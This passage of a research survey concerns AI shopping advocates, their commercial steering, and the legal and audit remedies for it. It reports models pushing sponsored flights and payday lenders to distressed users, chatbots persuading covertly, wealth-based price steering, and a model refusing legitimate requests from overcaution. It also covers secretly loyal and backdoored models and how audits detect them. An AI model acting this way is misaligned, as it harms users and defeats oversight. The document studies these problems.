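One remedy is to tell the model to put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they did not always stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. The researchers do not explain why, but the result suggests that an operator should test a loyalty instruction before relying on it.

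Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and found that a more specific request worked better. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% with the open models and from 53.0% to zero with OpenAI's. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify.

This remedy works only if the user knows to ask and the assistant lists every relevant option. It is also less useful when the sponsored product is itself harmful. In another of their tests, the operator's instructions promoted payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations. These two models are old, but the ten open models, some from 2026, promoted a lender 95.8% of the time.

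The exact rates may not be reliable. In their first attempt at the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored recommendation rate of only 4.7%, because the model that judged the answers reached its length limit before giving a verdict.

### What happens to the people they advise

These tests used simulated users, so they do not show whether people would follow the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

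| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

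If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their choices would have been sponsored books. Moving from search to chat made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled the rate. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias. The figures for how accurately people identified the promoted books count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. People who did notice bias usually identified those books correctly.

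The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could be anything from none to a drop of about 12 points. The labeled and unlabeled versions also ran a few weeks apart, so differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparison.

The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and they often made the others look worse by attaching caveats to them. These caveats were a better predictor of people choosing the sponsored book than praise for it was. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. If they did, labeling the sponsored book would not solve much of the problem, because readers would still have no warning to doubt the criticism of the other books.

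The experiment measures steering better than it measures harm. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those who had been persuaded kept it about as often as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, and most of those who had kept it still did. The books were free to participants and came from lists of popular titles, so a sponsored one could be a good choice. In the flight experiment, the cost to the user was clear, but no real person was choosing. Neither study shows how much money people lose when an advocate they rely on works for a sponsor.

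### The case for a legal duty

Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure useful but insufficient. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to choose instead. An agent's user may never see the options it rejected, and may have authorized it to buy without asking. The limited effect of labels in the book experiment supports their argument, although those participants at least saw the labels before choosing.

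They propose a duty of loyalty with four obligations:

- Companies would disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests, for example by booking an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.
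- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else, such as advertising or model training.
- They would get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive areas such as finance.

These obligations are modeled on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to an operator that collects competitive intelligence from its users' purchases.

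Agency law does not automatically impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies. It treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, so the software cannot be the legal agent. The company is unlikely to qualify either, because a principal must directly control the agent's actions, and users do not have that control over the company. New legislation or regulation would therefore have to create the duty. One proposal, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

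The duty of loyalty would fall on the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. A duty on the agent itself would be unenforceable because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages.

The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2024 it took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. But that case concerned advertising claims, and an agent can do everything its operator advertises while still favouring companies that pay the operator.

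### Objections to the duty

"Best interests" is a vague standard. An advocate that recommends a closer hotel over a cheaper one may be serving its user or earning its operator a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues narrow the duty to the task the user has delegated, but this does not settle which hotel is better. A more practical test is whether the advocate would have recommended the same hotel without the commission. An investigator could run the same request with and without the payment and compare the answers, much as Wu and colleagues randomly changed which airlines were sponsors.

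The duty would also cost money. Advertising and data pay for free services, and companies would have to insure against claims or fight them in court. To limit the burden, the brief proposes starting with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but the first stage would not cover an advocate that buys headphones or negotiates an internet bill.

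Companies also have obligations to shareholders. The brief argues that healthcare and financial firms already balance these against duties to patients and clients, which sometimes take priority. The conflict is harder when one operator serves both sides of a deal. If the same company acts for the buyer and the seller of a used bicycle, every dollar it saves the buyer is a dollar less for the seller. The company could keep the two agents' information separate, as law firms sometimes do, but it would still have to avoid favouring the client who pays more for its service.

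Finally, users may never detect a breach. If an operator steers a million purchases and each costs the user an extra $16, users lose $16 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $16. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits are not enough. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, and agents to carry credentials that link their actions to a responsible company. Incident reports would help when an agent makes an unauthorized purchase. They would do less about quiet steering, which the company doesn't want to report. Finding it may require outside audits.

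### Loyalty by contract

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) suggests that companies promise specific, checkable behaviour in their contracts with users. He calls this Observable Contractual Loyalty, and it does not depend on new legislation.

Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no duty of loyalty in any of them. The terms warn that outputs may be wrong, provide the service "as is" and limit what the company must pay if something goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Its terms also state that users "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy." A user who followed this advice would have to repeat much of the work they had delegated.

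Paying for a subscription did not change the company's legal duties in any of the four cases. Nonprofit status does not guarantee a duty of loyalty either. Consumer Reports' general user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship, which would carry that duty. These documents cover general services rather than dedicated advocates, and a company that builds an advocate on another company's model could add its own promises.

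Under Greenwood's scheme, one document lists the company's duties and another sets out what the user has authorized, including spending limits, approved shops and excluded products. The contract's loyalty rule forbids the company from letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. Read literally, this would allow a company to sell recommendations if it disclosed that it was doing so, and the book experiment suggests that such notices may protect users poorly. The contract's accompanying test is stricter, requiring that the payment have no influence at all.

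Greenwood points to legal software as a precedent. American courts have extended the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications to some outsiders who act as the lawyer's agents, so software companies that want law firms as customers often accept a limited agency role and strict confidentiality. However, law firms have a professional reason to reject software without these protections, while most shoppers never read the terms, so competition may produce loyal agents for lawyers well before it produces them for shoppers.

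### Testing a loyalty contract

To show how such promises could be checked, Greenwood wrote the duties and a sample user's authorizations into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. He gave it 40 scenarios about consumers and 7 about businesses, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones.

The test for conflicts of interest applied in only two of the 40 consumer scenarios, because the others gave the model no sign that a seller was paying for the recommendation. The model passed both. A model that failed half of such tests would still pass both a quarter of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of loyalty when money is at stake.

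Such a test can easily mislead. In one scenario, the user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and the agent was expected to disclose a referral commission and recommend a tool on its merits. But the request never mentioned the commission, and in an earlier run the software recorded a pass because it had detected no payment. Greenwood corrected this, and the conflict test now counts as not applicable.

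In all seven failures, the model refused a legitimate request. It would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it interpreted its permission to buy from certain shops as a ban on anything else. An advocate this cautious would in many cases be safe from bribery only because it gave no advice. Greenwood suggests more clearly stating the duty to act and adding examples of permitted tasks, but he did not test whether this helps.

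The model also had no operator pressing it to favour a sponsor, unlike the models in the flight experiment. A harder test would combine a loyalty contract with a commission and private instructions to earn that commission, since a company that breaks its promise to users could give its advocate those instructions.

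## Whether users can check their own advocate

A loyalty contract protects a user only if somebody notices when the operator breaks it. Noticing a breach may be as hard for the user as judging a seller's AI.

### The case that delegation only moves the imbalance

A shop has a record of what a customer bought there, but an advocate that handles all of a person's shopping and reads their email also has information about their income, their plans and what they pay everywhere else. A disloyal operator could exploit this information, and a model may use it against the user even if nobody tells it to.

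Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" from 32 invented users, along with access to each user's profile or inbox. No sponsor was involved, and the requests did not mention wealth. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap in recommended price between rich and poor users was $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. Across the models, recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthier users and $51 less for poorer users than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user.

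The researchers accept that the gap does not by itself show harm, since a more expensive flight may be better. But some models still acted on the user's wealth when the user asked for the cheapest option. Whether withholding data helped depended on the kind of data. Blocking financial information nearly closed the gap for flights, but blocking employment information widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the remaining information.

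Users may not notice such steering, just as people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker model acted for them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that people who use an assistant for a long time cannot reliably tell whether its answers serve them or its developer, since each answer can look helpful on its own. A user could ask a second AI to check the first, but would then have to decide whether to trust the second.

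### The case for trusting one advocate

Someone who uses the same advocate to buy from a hundred different sellers gets far more evidence about the advocate than about any one seller. Suppose the advocate steers its user into paying 3% too much on average, while individual prices vary around a fair price with a standard deviation of 10%. The user couldn't detect this from one purchase, but after 100 purchases the standard error of the average is 1%, so they could detect the 3% overcharge. This check requires knowing a fair price for each purchase, which few people would collect but an auditor could.

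The user can also compare the advocate with a competitor and leave if it does badly, which no customer can do with every seller's AI they deal with.

People already trust human agents whose work they cannot fully judge. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) compare an AI agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, and cite agency law as a precedent. They also argue that AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help wealthy people get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Liu notes that a human negotiator is judged on fulfilling their duties to the client, not just on closing a deal.

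This comparison supports delegation only if AI advocates have similar safeguards. A lawyer can lose their licence, and a client can complain to a professional body. The consumer terms that Greenwood reviewed include no duty of loyalty, so users may have neither protection. A biased instruction can also affect every user of an AI advocate at once, though a good audit can protect them all.

### When delegation pays

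An advocate does not have to be perfectly loyal to be worth having. Delegation pays if:

L₀ > L₁ + S + F

Suppose a user would lose $100 a month to sellers without an advocate (L₀) and still loses $30 to them with one (L₁). The user also loses $25 to the advocate's own steering (S) and pays a $20 fee (F). The total cost with the advocate is $75, so the user is $25 better off despite the steering. If the fee were $100 a month, the price of Muse's more expensive subscription, the same advocate would leave the user $55 worse off.

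The condition also shows how much an operator could take from its user. With these figures, the user gains from delegating as long as steering costs them less than $50. An operator that knew this could steer them at a cost of $49 and leave them a gain of $1. Competition would limit this only if users could tell which advocates steer them less.

| Term | Example | What the user can observe |
|---|---|---|
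| Loss to sellers without an advocate | $100 | An estimate, from purchases they make alone |
| Remaining loss to sellers | $30 | The price paid, but not the best price available |
| Loss to steering | $25 | Very little, because it looks like ordinary bad luck or weak bargaining |
| Fee | $20 | The exact amount |

A user can decide whether to keep the advocate without knowing every term. They could choose some purchases at random, make them without the advocate, and compare the results with similar purchases it made. In the example, this comparison would show that the advocate saves $45 a month before the fee. It would not show whether the remaining $55 loss came from weak bargaining or disloyalty, and it could mislead a user who compared only prices and missed a drop in quality.

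The fee is the easiest part of an advocate's cost to see, which favours advocates that appear free. An advocate that charges no fee but steers its user into spending an extra $45 costs as much in total as one that charges $20 and steers its user into spending an extra $25. Most people would probably choose the one with no fee.

### Activity logs and audits

A log could provide some of the missing evidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a company's purchasing agent that records how it evaluates suppliers, each step of a negotiation and any human decisions. A manager approves unusual commitments, and software checks for patterns over several months, such as repeated deals on poor terms. A consumer's advocate could keep a similar record, including the products it rejected and any payments its operator received.

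Few users would read such a log, but software could check it. Liu's benchmark automatically checks records of simulated negotiations for breaches of duties such as confidentiality and obedience. The checks work in a simulation because the researcher knows the lowest price the seller would accept. A real log would show that the advocate paid $146, but not that the seller would have accepted $130.

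An operator could also alter the log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have falsified the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by someone a consumer body appointed, using different software, would still get only a 1 if it relied on logs that the operator controls. Sealing records so that later changes are visible would raise the grade for evidence. A sealed record can still be incomplete, so the auditor also needs to know what the record leaves out.

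According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, companies pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms. National Law Review reports that Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, supports independent audits and "algorithmic nutrition labels" for shopping agents. A label could list the operator's sources of income and the results of paired tests, and most shoppers could understand it more easily than a log.

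### A second advocate from another provider

A user could give two advocates the same request and compare their answers. They could also repeat a request without personal data to see whether the recommendation changes. In one of Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, an agent with no information about the user recommended a $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class ticket.

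The second advocate helps less if it runs on the same model, because it may have the same blind spots. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the probability that k such checkers all miss a fault is:

P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Here γ is the probability that a shared weakness makes every checker miss the fault, and q is the probability that each misses it for its own reasons. If γ is 0.3 and q is 0.2, one checker misses 44% of faults, two together miss 33%, and ten together still miss 30%. If the second checker were fully independent of the first and also missed 44% on its own, the two together would miss 19%.

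AI models are rarely fully independent of one another. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Different brands of advocate may also run on the same underlying model, so users would need to know which model each one uses.

In the earlier example, a second $20 subscription would cut the user's gain from $25 to $5 unless comparing the two advocates also reduced steering. The second operator would also receive the user's data. Using the second advocate only for large purchases, and telling it little about the user, would reduce both the expense and the amount of data shared.

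### Whether tests can detect hidden loyalties

An operator can bias an advocate through written instructions, which an auditor with access can read. A bias trained into the model is harder to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The paper is mainly about political power, but a company could in principle train a shopping agent to favour a retailer.

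*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI investigator could find such traits in 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties. The investigator questioned each model and then offered up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as self-promotion. It did much worse on models trained with some methods, and tools that helped on easier models often helped little on these.

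Every model in the test had something to hide, so the results do not show how often the investigator would accuse an honest one. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more.

A loyalty that appears only in rare situations is even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who did not know whom a model favoured could barely distinguish it from an ordinary model. Detection improved when they knew the beneficiary, but remained low. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that models with hidden triggers are also hard to detect, since they behave normally almost all the time, but it identifies three signs that could reveal them.

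This evidence gives a practical reason to make operators disclose their commercial partners. Shoppers may ignore the list, but an auditor could use it to decide which sellers to test the advocate for favoring. An advocate that steers users to partners often enough to earn its operator much money should also be easier to catch than a model whose hidden bias appears only in response to one rare political question.

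### Certification and the GliaNet pledge

Certification would let users rely on someone else's checks. The GliaNet Alliance, which promotes one version of this idea, describes itself in *ethical tech + ethical governance = massive positive market change* as a coalition of about 24 for-profit technology companies that want to create a new sector of trustworthy intermediaries.

*The GliaNet Fiduciaries™ Pledge*, in DataPal's version, has three tiers. The first is a duty of care, which includes not sharing a client's personal data without consent. The second is a "thin" duty of loyalty, which requires the company to resolve conflicts of interest in the client's favour. The third is a "thick" duty to actively promote the client's interests. A personal AI advocate would need the third, since a duty to avoid harm would not oblige it to look for a better price.

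The pledge is weaker than these duties suggest. DataPal states that the pledge does not in itself create a legal fiduciary relationship, and that its own responsibilities depend on "commercially reasonable efforts." The text names no outside auditor and sets no penalty for breaking the pledge.

Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion with GliaNet about a "Loyal Agent" trustmark. Participants disagreed about whether to use three tiers or a single standard. They considered having Consumer Reports lead the certification, founding a professional association, or building a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies on social and environmental standards. Planned next steps included research on which trustmarks work for consumers. In June 2026, attendees at a meeting organized by NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance were still asking which institutions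 would enforce a loyal agent's duties.

A trustmark could also give false confidence because, like a disclosure about a seller's AI, it could be out of date the day after it was issued. The certifier would therefore need to keep running unannounced tests and be able to withdraw the mark.

### Local models and portable profiles

Running the advocate on the user's own device removes the operator's daily control over its instructions but does not guarantee good service. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents acting for a user through a platform with other interests. A checklist and a software firewall each closed at most a small part of the gap between these models and a simple rule-based agent. The models had more trouble with the platform's requests for data and the user's own consent rules than with biased rankings.

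Running a model locally also requires a capable computer and some expertise. A developer can train a hidden loyalty into an open model before releasing it, so a user who runs the model on their own computer may still not know how it will behave.

Kapoor and colleagues propose portable profiles, which would let users take their data to another provider. These profiles would also make comparisons between advocates fairer, because both could start with the same information. But the old provider may keep a copy unless it is required to delete the data, and sharing a profile with more providers gives more companies a chance to misuse it.

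### Collective advocates

A consumer body could run an advocate for its members, or hire a company to run one under its supervision. Pooling members' results could reveal steering as well as personalized prices. The body could also afford better checks, because a $500,000 audit would cost 100,000 members $5 each. Pattison and colleagues expect that agents could help users identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints or a move to another company. An internet provider would take a threat to leave more seriously from 100,000 customers than from one.

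Members would still have to trust the body's managers. A body that both ran an advocate and certified others would be judging its own competitors. Its members might also disagree about whether low prices matter more than, say, good working conditions at suppliers. A government could offer a public advocate instead, but *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and lock people in.

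### Users with strong and weak advocates

Even if every advocate were loyal, some people would be better served than others. Sharp and colleagues divide this inequality into availability, quality and quantity. Some people will have no agent, some will have a weak one, and some will be able to run many at once. A wealthy user could have 20 agents search and negotiate in parallel while someone on a free plan waits for one. The researchers note that extra agents help less when they are very similar. They also note that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on their agents, so they are more exposed to poor quality or interruptions.

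Delegation can benefit all users and still widen the gap between them. Suppose two users each lose $100 a month without an advocate. A basic advocate cuts one user's total cost to $75, while a premium one cuts the other's to $40. Both are better off, but the first user's cost is now $35 a month higher than the second's.

Greenwood suggests that companies could sell any customer, at a market price, an "agency-grade" agent with contractual duties of loyalty and confidentiality. This could make loyal agents commercially viable, but people who can't pay would be left with agents that have weaker duties to them.

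Pattison and colleagues take the problem seriously but doubt that it is necessarily worse than existing inequality, since platforms already have great power over their users and wealthy people already hire experts. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether society should judge differences between agents more strictly than differences between human advisers. They see promise in "universal basic agency", which would guarantee everyone an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones.

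### What people lose when they stop shopping

The calculation so far includes only money. In an article for The Conversation, Bartholomew and Becher argue that people also value shopping for themselves. Looking forward to a purchase can make people happier than the purchase itself. Choosing fair-trade coffee lets people express their values, and choosing a gift shows attention to the recipient. Shopping also brings people together when they browse with friends or chat with sales staff.

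People also want to feel in control. Bartholomew and Becher cite a study in which participants planning a trip were told their choices could be predicted, and then deliberately picked options that did not match their stated preferences. They also cite a Bain & Company survey in which most consumers did not want an AI agent to complete a purchase on its own.

These objections apply more to holidays and presents than to internet bills, which few people enjoy negotiating. An advocate could handle the bill and leave the holiday to its user, or suggest three hotels without choosing one. Bartholomew also wants users to have an "off" switch, according to National Law Review. Even so, users may find it hard to take a task back from an advocate, because people can lose skills they stop using.

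Loss of skill also distorts the test of whether delegation pays. Suppose that after several years of delegating, the user shops less well and would lose $130 a month without an advocate, up from $100. The advocate now seems $30 more valuable, although its service has not improved. Its operator could also increase its steering from $25 to almost $80 before the user would do better alone.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce dependence by explaining their reasoning and teaching users over time. An operator that profits from dependence has little reason to build such an agent. Users can partly protect themselves by still making a few purchases without the advocate, which keeps them in practice and gives them current prices to compare with the ones it gets.

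## Whether businesses must admit outside agents

Even a loyal advocate is of little use if a business refuses to deal with it. No general law in the United States requires a business to admit a customer's AI agent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that a company whose agent shops on Amazon for users is probably not breaking hacking law. A bill now in the Senate would give users of the largest platforms a right to send an agent.

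### How agents get in and how businesses keep them out

An outside agent can operate a browser on the user's own computer, where the user is already logged in, or run on its operator's servers and log in with the user's password. In both cases it sees the pages a customer would see. Some businesses instead offer a dedicated interface for exchanging structured requests between the agent's software and the business's software. Through it, the agent gets only the information and functions that the business has chosen to offer.

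Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has a built-in agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes that when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

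A business can forbid agents in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who use them. It can also block any software that identifies itself as an agent in its user-agent string, the line of text that browsers send to websites to identify themselves. If an agent doesn't identify itself, the site has to guess from the agent's behaviour. A business can also withdraw a dedicated interface, charge more for it, or sue the agent's operator.

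Retailers disagree about how much to let outside agents do, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the Coach brand, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

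Walmart's approach would be a poor fit for an advocate because, after handing over the basket, it could not check the last steps for hidden fees. Amazon's refusal affects more purchases. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. An advocate that Amazon shuts out can still recommend a product sold there, but the user has to go through checkout and place the order.

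### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first succeeded in blocking the Assistant.

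Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon counted among its losses the hours its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

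In March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the order required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on August 4.

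The main question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop's website. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and takes its directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. The court sided with Perplexity, reasoning that the statute punishes a person or company that gains entry to a computer, and that on these facts the user gained entry, using the Assistant as a tool.

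Smith added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, which courts must read narrowly when it is ambiguous. Amazon's interpretation could have left customers open to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it. Amazon's expert found security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon.

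Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is back in the district court, and Perplexity can keep operating until the case is decided.

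The ruling also does not give advocates a right of access. The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. The decision does not stop Amazon from trying to block Comet by technical means.

The result may also depend on how an agent is built. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures, a service that combined a user's social networks on one page, liable under the CFAA because it kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In the Comet case, the court distinguished Power Ventures partly because it had only assumed in the earlier case that the company had accessed Facebook. An advocate that logs in from its operator's servers would be easier to compare to Power Ventures than Comet was. Operators therefore have a legal reason to run their advocates on users'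 devices.

### Why consumers have no right to a representative

Rory Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the 1930s. New Deal laws strengthened outside help for workers by giving unions access to them, and for investors by imposing heightened duties on investment advisers. For consumers, Congress instead authorized the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1938 to prohibit unfair and deceptive practices, but did nothing to support anyone who might help a buyer deal with a seller. Van Loo considers this understandable, because such helpers barely existed at the time, even for people buying a home.

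Businesses have since used lawsuits and technical barriers to stop tools that would help their customers. Van Loo's main example is Block Party, an app that the software engineer Tracy Chou released after being harassed online. It let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter then ended the app's free access, and the startup closed. A business can therefore shut out a tool by charging more for access than the tool's developer can pay.

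Van Loo argues that regulators cannot keep up by banning one tactic at a time, since companies have countless ways to make people pay more. He wants lawmakers to consider which outside parties could help, remove the barriers those parties face, and hold them to a high standard of loyalty where users cannot judge their work. Some laws already do part of this. A 2018 California law lets consumers obtain their data in a form they can pass to another service. Federal law requires credit card companies to investigate disputed charges, and the card companies can withhold payment from the shop in the meantime.

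The comparison with unions is a better argument for a right of access than for trusting the companies that would use that right. Union members can vote out their leaders, but an advocate's users usually have no say in how its operator runs it. Van Loo himself discusses the limited evidence that the newer laws work.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill addresses both access and loyalty. He released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and some later accounts still describe it as a draft. But the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that he introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051 and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says it is still pending there.

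The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. These platforms would have to maintain an interface through which a user's chosen agent could shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user." An internet provider with 30 million customers could still refuse to deal with its customers' advocates.

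The platform could limit heavy use and charge for it, but only in reasonable proportion to its costs and risks. An operator could ask the FTC to review a fee, which might have helped Block Party. A platform that rejected an agent on privacy or security grounds would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC, and give the operator time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The operator could appeal. The draft also prohibits changing an interface to undermine outside agents.

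Operators, including people who run an advocate only for themselves, would have to register with the FTC before their agents used these interfaces. The FTC could let operators vouch for their own compliance when they register, and it or a recognized certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could remove an operator whose agent violated its duties.

A certified operator would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any single operator or platform. This is a weak test of independence, because a certifier that earned 40% of its income from each of two operators and 20% from a third would pass.

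The bill would not directly protect an agent like Comet's. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill would give agents a separate way to connect, where platforms could apply special security rules and revoke access. Perplexity might have to build a version of its agent that connects this way to benefit from the new right.

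### Which agents would owe duties to their users

Summaries of the bill differ on whose agents the duties cover. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* ties the duties to the platform's own agent. The June draft imposes them on every "custodial user agent," whoever supplies it, defined as software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on their behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Another clause lets the FTC set special terms for custodial user agents that platforms provide, so the category includes both outside agents and platform agents.

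Under the draft, such an agent must:

- protect the user's data, and use it only for the delegated task and never for advertising;
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user and follow their directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to anyone else's agent.

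Users could not agree to waive these duties. The ban on advertising is therefore stricter than the duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, which would allow it with the user's informed consent.

The draft leaves gaps. A platform could argue that an assistant built into its app is not a custodial user agent because customers never formally authorized it to represent them. An advocate that dealt only with smaller shops would also fall outside the definition. The draft forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user," but a hidden commission goes to the operator, not the software. A court might read the clause to include operators, and the ban on foreseeable harm would cover some of the same conduct. Naming operators and their commercial partners would still be safer.

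Enforcement would depend heavily on the FTC. PYMNTS, summarizing an analysis by the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that a Supreme Court decision this year upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. When the FTC decides which agents Amazon must admit, it could therefore be more exposed to political pressure than the bill seems to account for.

### The European approach

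Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, the European Commission designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorize, free and continuous access to the data that the users provide or generate on the platform. An advocate could use this access to learn what its user has bought.

Reading a purchase history is different from making a purchase, however, and the act as adopted gives a user's agent no general right to place orders or change settings, which is the main right in Warner's bill. The act's obligations fall on gatekeepers, so it imposes no duty of loyalty on the outside agent. PYMNTS describes its enforcement as slow. In the United States, Warner's earlier attempt to open up platforms, the ACCESS Act of 2019, did not become law.

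### The case for keeping agents out

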